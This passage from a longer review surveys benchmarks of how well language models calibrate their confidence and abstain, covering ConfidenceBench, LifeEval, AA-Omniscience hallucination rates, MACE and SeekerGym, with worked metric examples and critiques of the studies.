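Most of the training experiments above used small open models. Researchers study how well commercial models judge their own answers by testing the finished products. In some tests, the model gives a confidence with each answer, and researchers compare it with whether the answer was correct. Other tests only count how often a model declines to answer, and a model can do well on those without being calibrated.

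### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for ConfidenceBench and keep them private, so that developers can't train models on them. The questions come in four groups of 50:

- **Spatial reasoning.** Someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom, then turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble?
- **Precise arithmetic.** Take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to the nearest integer (4 × 21.35, which gives 85).
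- **Word lookup.** Which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of the second Harry Potter book?
- **Unknowable facts.** What colour was the kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

The researchers asked each model for a letter and a confidence rating, given as a whole number from 0 to 100, and told it that 25 means a random guess among the four options. They counted a refusal or unusable answer as a random guess with 25% confidence. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. The newest, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

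Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. But that is an odd yardstick for models that get well over half of the questions right, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A more useful reference is the score each model would have had if it had attached its own average accuracy, a, to every answer. That score is a(1 − a), and the fourth column gives it for seven of the models and for a human tester:

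| Tested | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
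| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini got more answers right, while Opus 4.6 was better at giving its right and wrong answers different confidence. This cut Opus 4.6's score by 44% compared with giving the same confidence for every answer, and Gemini's by 28%. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the random guesser but clearly better than it would have done with the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence was still informative.

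Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence in every answer. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. Although it was one of the newest models in the study, it scored worse than Google's older 2.5 models.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning effort both improve calibration. The support for this is mixed. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, but the low-effort score varied between runs by about 0.016. The smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano scored 0.131 and 0.133, better than GPT-5 at low effort.

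The comparison with people uses one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute for each question. Two models beat this person's Brier score by 0.002, which is less than the variation between one model's runs. The volunteer's published accuracy figures are also inconsistent. They are 88% on arithmetic, 92% on spatial reasoning, 56% on word lookup and 28% on unknowable facts. With 50 questions in each group, these average 66%, not the 70.5% given for the whole test.

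On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, probably because some of these facts are easy to guess. Someone who knows what kiosks in Madrid tend to look like can favour one colour without having seen the kiosk in question. The prompt may also contribute. It assigns 25% to guessing, so a model that recognises it can't know the answer may report that number without considering how good its guess is. These questions therefore test whether a model notices that it lacks information, but they are a poor test of whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

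### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues found that models averaged 88% confidence but 79% accuracy, and that the gap varied widely with the kind of question. The 11 models they tested, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than the best in ConfidenceBench. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

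Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty and little else:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached.
2. The model estimates the person's age at death. It also states the probability that this estimate is within a given distance of the truth, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
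3. The researchers compute the true probability from US life tables.

If the model guesses age k and the permitted distance is r years, the true probability is

p = Σ (chance of reaching age i) × (chance of dying at age i)

where the sum runs over every age i from k − r to k + r. Suppose a model guesses 85 and has to be within one year. The person has a 50% chance of reaching 84, and the chances of dying at 84, 85 and 86, for someone who reaches each age, are 8%, 9% and 10%. The true probability is then 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.46 × 0.09 + 0.419 × 0.10, or about 12%. Most calibration tests know only whether each answer was right, so they need many answers to estimate a probability. LifeEval has the probability for every single question.

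The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B came within four points of that, so the models chose sensible ages. They differed mainly in their confidence:

| Model | True chance of success | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
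| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. At a slope of 0, confidence falls as fast as the chance of success. At a slope of 1, confidence stays the same however hard the question is, which is roughly what Claude Haiku 3 did.

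On the hardest questions, which had a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On the easiest, which had a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in which they are most overconfident on hard questions and become underconfident on easy ones.

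Michael and colleagues favour a simple explanation, regression to the mean, which doesn't require any wish to appear competent. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the person or model notices it. Confidence therefore stays closer to its average than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The effect can appear even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 50% chance on the other half, but can't tell the two halves apart. The best it can do is state 70% every time. Its ECE is then zero, but it is 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half.

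That defence doesn't work for LifeEval, because the difficulty is visible in the question. Getting within one year is harder than getting within 20, so a model that states the same confidence for both isn't using that information. The low slopes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 show that models can use it.

Those two are among five models marketed as reasoning models. Across the five, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance of success, compared with 0.48 for the six chat models. Michael and colleagues see a parallel with people, who become less overconfident when they reflect on why they might be wrong. However, the prompt also told the chat models to reason step by step, and several of them are older or smaller, so thinking may not explain the difference.

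Because of the hard-easy effect, the nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions as much as on the models. From the hardest to the easiest LifeEval questions, the true chance of being right rose by 82 points, while confidence rose by 46. On a straight line through those two results, confidence matches the true chance at about 66%, so the same models would look overconfident on a test where they were right half the time and underconfident on one where they were right 90% of the time.

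How well a model appears to judge its own answers also depends on which answers the researchers counted. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. These exclusions may have removed some of the clearest expressions of doubt.

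### Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA

Two better-known benchmarks contain questions that their authors chose to be hard for models, which makes overconfidence almost certain. Humanity's Last Exam, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in early 2025, has 2,500 questions by experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark's calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gap in each bin, so that large gaps count for more:

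calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / n) × (accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b)² )

The first models tested got fewer than 10% of the questions right, and their calibration errors were above 70% because they gave their wrong answers with high confidence.

Part of this came from the authors keeping only questions that leading models of the time mostly failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test made up of only those 200 questions, the model will have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy, so its calibration error will be 80% even though it was perfectly calibrated on the original 1,000. The bias is greatest for the models that the authors used to filter the questions and for others that make the same mistakes.

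Calibration error on such a test also falls as models become more accurate, even if their confidence stays the same. A model that is always 90% confident has an error of 82% when it gets 8% of the questions right, and 40% when it gets half of them right. Comparing the calibration of old and new models on Humanity's Last Exam therefore requires comparing their accuracy too.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the new set and GPT-6.2 Astra second. These rankings reflect how many questions the models can answer and don't show whether their confidence has become better calibrated.

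SimpleQA's short factual questions have a similar bias, because OpenAI's question writers chose ones that its GPT-4 models tended to get wrong. OpenAI measured calibration in two ways when it released SimpleQA in 2024. It asked models to give a confidence percentage with each answer, and it asked each question 100 times to see whether more frequent answers were more likely to be right. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but all of them overstated their confidence. Tao and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 show that newer models still differ widely on these questions.

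### Counting guesses

Other tests let the model decline to answer. *Do large language models know what they don't know?* (2023) measured whether models recognise questions they lack the knowledge to answer. AbstentionBench (2025) covered many kinds of unanswerable questions. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, it showed that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

The most prominent current test of this kind, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), has 6,000 difficult but answerable questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

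The test's second measure is the hallucination rate. "Hallucination" is a common word for a false statement that a model presents as fact, but the rate has a narrower definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The denominator leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means that it answered about 21 of the other 35 questions wrongly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong.

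Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in October. Google's models had far lower rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The headline of a 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, although Argon had the lower rate. Carbon had the highest net score.

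The published scores make it possible to work out roughly how many answers were right and wrong. If few answers are only partly right, the share of right answers is (net score + rate) / (1 + rate), with both as fractions. For Claude Fable 5.1 the accuracy is known, so the calculation gives the rate instead:

| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
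| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | 59% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 48 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 46 | about 69% | 68% | 22% | 76% |

Out of 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gives about seven more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones. On these figures, Opus is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

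### Why the hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration

The calculation of the hallucination rate doesn't use any stated confidence, so it can't show whether a model's 90% means 90%. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half, and it knows which are which. Its results depend on when it chooses to answer:

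| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Declines 50 questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 |
| Answers only when it is at least 50% confident | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 40 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The model has the same knowledge and the same calibrated confidence in every row, but its rate ranges from 100% to 0%. Two models can also have the same rate but different calibration. If each gives 45 right answers and five wrong ones and declines 50 questions, both have a rate of 9%. The one that states 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, while the one that states 100% has an ECE of 0.10.

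The second and third rows show that the rate partly reflects how well a model judges itself. Both policies decline 50 questions, but choosing them by confidence lowers the rate from 29% to 9%. A reader also needs to know how many questions the model declined, because a low rate may only mean that it declines nearly everything. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from an earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. This is far more likely because it rarely tried to answer than because it judged its knowledge better than every frontier model did.

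A model can also have a higher hallucination rate than another even when its answers are more reliable. When the test was new, Claude 4.1 Opus had one of the lowest rates, 48%, and a net score of 4.8, which implies that it got about 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53% and a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which means it got about 41% wrong. When Gemini answered, it was right about 56% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude. Its hallucination rate was still nearly twice as high because it almost never declined to answer.

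Large changes between one model and the next are therefore hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had lowered OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51%, with only a modest rise in accuracy. Both models probably declined many questions on which their predecessors had guessed wrongly. The new models may be better at telling which answers are doubtful, or the old models may already have been able to tell fairly well but answered anyway. Comparing the old and new models' confidence ratings on the same questions could show which explanation is right.

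A model with a lower rate on this test may not make fewer mistakes elsewhere either. In The Decoder's fact-checking test, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements in initial trials, which was worse than Gemini 3 Pro.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones, which lowered most models' net scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September. Leaked questions seem to be a smaller problem, since net scores on published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

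Despite its limits as a measure, the hallucination rate changes how much developers gain when their models guess. Kalai and colleagues had urged mainstream benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now does so to some extent. It combines nine tests into a score out of 100, with up to 10 points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to five for "non-hallucination". If non-hallucination is 100% minus the rate, the model in the example would score 6 points by answering everything and 9 by answering only when it was at least 50% confident. But it would score 5 points by declining every question, only one fewer than by answering them all and getting 60% right.

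## Confidence when several answers are right

Most tests of confidence use questions with one right answer, so if a model gives different answers to the same question, some must be wrong. When a question has several right answers, a model can vary its answers without making a mistake, but the usual confidence scores still count that variation as uncertainty.

### Two drugs for one headache

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model answers two questions 20 times each and is right 18 times on both. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it says acetaminophen 18 times, so sampling agreement is 90%. Asked for a headache drug sold without a prescription, it says ibuprofen 12 times and acetaminophen 6 times. Agreement is only 60% for ibuprofen and 30% for acetaminophen, although the model is right just as often.

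Semantic entropy has the same problem. If the two wrong answers name the same drug, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the same as in the earlier example with Paris, Lyon and Nice. The entropy is 0.90 nats in both cases, but the model is right 90% of the time in the drug example and 60% of the time in the city example.

Token confidence also falls, because the right answers have to share the probability, as LeCun's two citizenships did.

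### The MACE benchmark

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions about award winners, political offices, regions of countries, types of number, rivers and languages. Each subject has 500 questions with one right answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six. Every question asks the model to name one item. A typical question asks for someone who won an award between two given years, and widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the rest of the wording. Annotators checked that the lists of right answers were complete, so that a model would not lose marks for a right answer missing from the list.

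The researchers tested 15 confidence methods on nine models, none of them recent. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B (in percent):

| Measure | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Token confidence | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| P(True), with other sampled answers shown | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
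| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement was about 3 points above accuracy for questions with one right answer and 26 points below it for questions with six. Stated confidence was far too high throughout, though the gap between it and accuracy shrank from 47 points to 31, mostly because accuracy rose.

Token confidence fell because the model splits probability among the right answers at the first token. For example, Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model that has learned both names must divide the probability between "Martin" and "Frederick". The entropy of the first token rose from 1.22 with one right answer to 1.68 with six.

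P(True) avoids this choice because the model judges one answer it has already written. With other sampled answers in the prompt, P(True) barely changed while accuracy rose by nearly 14 points. A well-calibrated score would have risen too.

Mixing questions with different numbers of right answers also made it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.802 on questions with one right answer to 0.753 on the full mixture. Token confidence fell from 0.809 to 0.738, and stated confidence from 0.584 to 0.558. Wang and colleagues say that the methods "collapse", which overstates these results. Agreement still ranked answers better on the full mixture than stated confidence did on questions with one right answer.

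### Why larger models lose more agreement

As the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B but only 5.6 for the 8B version. It fell by 17.5 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues explain that larger models know more of the right answers and so spread their samples over more of them. To check this, they grouped each model's samples by meaning and counted the groups with more than a minimal probability. Larger models had more of these groups, especially on questions with many right answers.

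This check is weaker than it looks because the number of groups and the level of agreement come from the same samples. More groups usually mean less agreement, regardless of what the model knows. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama-3.1-70B, but its agreement fell by only 7.9 points. It also repeated itself a lot when Li and colleagues asked it for theorems, so the drop probably depends on both how many answers a model knows and how much it varies them.

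### Adding up the answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy, semantic confidence aggregation, adds the token probabilities of all the sampled answers:

score = p(answer 1) + p(answer 2) + … + p(answer 20)

If a model gives 60% to ibuprofen and 30% to acetaminophen, and both are suitable, it should count as 90% confident that it can name a suitable drug. These percentages should be token probabilities, because a model that is guessing tends to spread its probability over many answers and give each one very little. Shares of the samples would not work, because they add up to 100% for every question.

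On the full mixture, the sum had an AUROC of 0.767 for Llama-3.1-70B, slightly better than the 0.753 for agreement. The sum also did best for most of the other models tested, but P(True) did better for Qwen2.5-32B, with 0.770 against the sum's 0.738.

The gain may be small partly because the sum counts an answer every time it appears. An answer with probability p appears about 20p times in 20 samples, so it adds about 20p² to the score. One right answer at 90% adds 16.2, while two at 60% and 30% add only 7.2 + 1.8 = 9.0, so the score still falls when the probability is split between right answers. Counting each distinct answer once would give 0.9 in both cases.

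The sum can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability, though it can still rank questions. It also applies to the question as a whole, so it can't show which sampled answers are wrong. A model that gives two wrong answers can score as highly as one that gives two right ones.

### What the answer probabilities can't reveal

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no formula can fully solve this problem using only the probabilities of a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a third of its probability to each of three drugs. All three may be suitable, or only one. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score that depends only on them is the same too.

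Tomov and colleagues also report that existing methods do little better than chance on questions with several answers. Their finding need not contradict the AUROC of about 0.75 on MACE, because they measure error differently, by comparing a model's answers with how often each right answer occurs in text. Asked for a princess in the film *Frozen*, an ideal model would say Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. A model that always said Elsa would never be wrong, but it would have a large error by this measure.

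Combining several scores doesn't remove the problem either, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). Its error predictions improved when a separate classifier first judged whether the question was ambiguous.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared matched versions of 539 questions. One version had a single right answer, and another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They scored 16 methods of estimating confidence by how much rejecting the least certain answers improved accuracy, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. All 16 did worse when several answers were right. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262. These scores are averages over five models, whose results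 differed widely. Stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but did very badly for Llama-3.3-70B.

A third version left out a detail needed to answer the question, and here the confidence estimates were too high rather than too low. The models almost never asked for clarification. They tended to pick one interpretation and answer it consistently, so they appeared more certain than they did on questions they got wrong. Agreement between a model's answers can therefore be low when the answers are right and high when the model has misread the question.

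### Asking for all the answers at once

Agreement works much better as a measure of confidence when the model has to give every answer instead of choosing one. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduces 2,042 questions that require several answers, covering world knowledge, maths and common sense. Most of the world-knowledge questions average four or five answers, but 50 have many more, such as one asking for all members of the Commonwealth of Nations. The researchers sampled five lists per question and measured how similar they were.

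On world knowledge, the AUROC of agreement averaged 0.810 for questions with one answer and 0.788 for lists. The small difference makes sense, because a model that knows the whole set can write the same list every time. The averages cover five older models whose results varied widely. From single-answer questions to lists, the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.621 for Qwen1.5-7B but rose from 0.758 to 0.850 for Mistral-7B.

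Stated confidence was again a poor guide to correctness. Most values were between 80 and 100, and the AUROC for lists was 0.619. The probability of the top token fell as the number of right answers grew, but the sum for the top five tokens stayed about the same. The models evidently kept most of the probability on a few candidates, however long the true list was. On maths and common-sense questions, token probabilities rose after the first item, so a later item could look more certain just because of its place in the list.

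Yang and colleagues scored the lists mainly by precision, so a model that named only three Commonwealth members could get full marks. If it named the same three every time, its answers would also agree perfectly. These results therefore show that agreement can help detect false items, but not missing ones.

### Items, lists and completeness

Suppose a model writes a list of five items and gives them well-calibrated confidences of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. The expected number of right items is the sum:

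0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.5

The expected precision is therefore 3.5/5, or 70%. This holds whether or not the errors are related.

The chance that the whole list is right does depend on how the errors are related. If they are independent, it is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

A model's confidence in each item doesn't determine its confidence in the whole list. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because the model has confused two prizes, the chance that every item is correct can be as high as 50%, the confidence in the weakest item. If they tend to occur separately, it can be as low as zero.

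Neither figure measures how much the list leaves out. Expected completeness is the expected number of right items divided by the size of the full set. For this list it is 70% if the set has five members, 35% if it has ten and 7% if it has 50. Dropping the two least certain items would raise the chance that everything on the list is right from 15% to 50%, but would lower the expected number of right items from 3.5 to 2.4, and so reduce expected completeness.

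A model with the correct size of the set could estimate how complete its list is by adding up its confidences and dividing by that size. In the earlier example, a model listed five of the eight constellations that begin with A and wrongly added Argo Navis. If it gave 95% to each of the five correct names and 25% to Argo Navis, the sum would be 5.0. Dividing by eight gives 62.5%, which is the list's actual completeness. If the model used six as the size of the set, it would estimate 83% from the same confidences. Many sets, such as the set of all theorems, have no agreed total to divide by.

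### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

Long answers raise the same problem, because one confidence score for a whole biography doesn't show which dates are doubtful. Researchers therefore split the text into claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim as a single, checkable factual assertion that makes sense without the rest of the answer. *LoVeC* (2025) notes that some methods score whole sentences instead.

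Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to write its answer as a list of claims with a confidence for each. When they rewarded accuracy and calibration together, the model tended to give high confidence to everything, so they trained the two separately. After teaching the format, they showed the model pairs of answers that differed only in their confidences, and trained it to prefer the one whose confidences matched the facts. They then rewarded correct claims, without applying that reward to the confidence numbers.

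In this last stage, each right claim added 1 point to the reward, and every claim, right or wrong, subtracted 0.6. Adding a claim with probability p of being right therefore changed the expected reward by p − 0.6, which was positive only if p was above 60%.

On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, the training raised AUROC from the original model's 0.541 to 0.667 and lowered ECE from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, it raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189 and the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.268.

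Users of this method can set a confidence threshold and remove every claim below it. The final answer shows the confidence of the remaining claims, but not how many the software removed or the model never wrote. Liu and Wang checked completeness separately against reference claims and report that it stayed competitive with the original model's.

### Can a model tell how much is missing?

Researchers have hardly measured whether a model can judge how complete a list it has written from memory is. Prato and colleagues tested whether models stopped after the right number of diary entries, but did not ask the models how many entries there were or how sure they were that they had listed them all.

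The closest direct test concerns search. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divided 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research into passages. It showed six models some of the passages from a document and asked what share of the document those passages made up. All the models saw the same selections, so differences in search skill did not affect the results.

Kim and colleagues scored the estimates with R², which has the same form as the skill score described earlier. A perfect set of estimates scores 1, and always guessing the average share scores 0. They also calculated how wide a margin each model's estimates needed to contain the true share 90% of the time. These are the results for Wikipedia:

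| Model | R² | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.43 | ±38 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | ±46 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | ±51 points |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | ±57 points |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | ±56 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.55 | ±74 points |

Four of the six models did worse than a constant guess. Even for the best one, an estimate of 50% meant the true share was probably between 12% and 88%. All the models overestimated when they had seen almost nothing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often estimated that a collection was nearly complete when most of it was missing.

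These results may not carry over to lists from memory. The number of passages in an article depends on its editors, so even an expert could only estimate it, whereas the number of constellations is a fact a model can learn. Also, none of the six models was a leading one in 2026. A closed-book version would be easy to run with sets like those in *KnowledgeBerg*. Researchers could ask a model for a list, the size of the full set and an estimate of the share it has covered, then compare both numbers with the reference.
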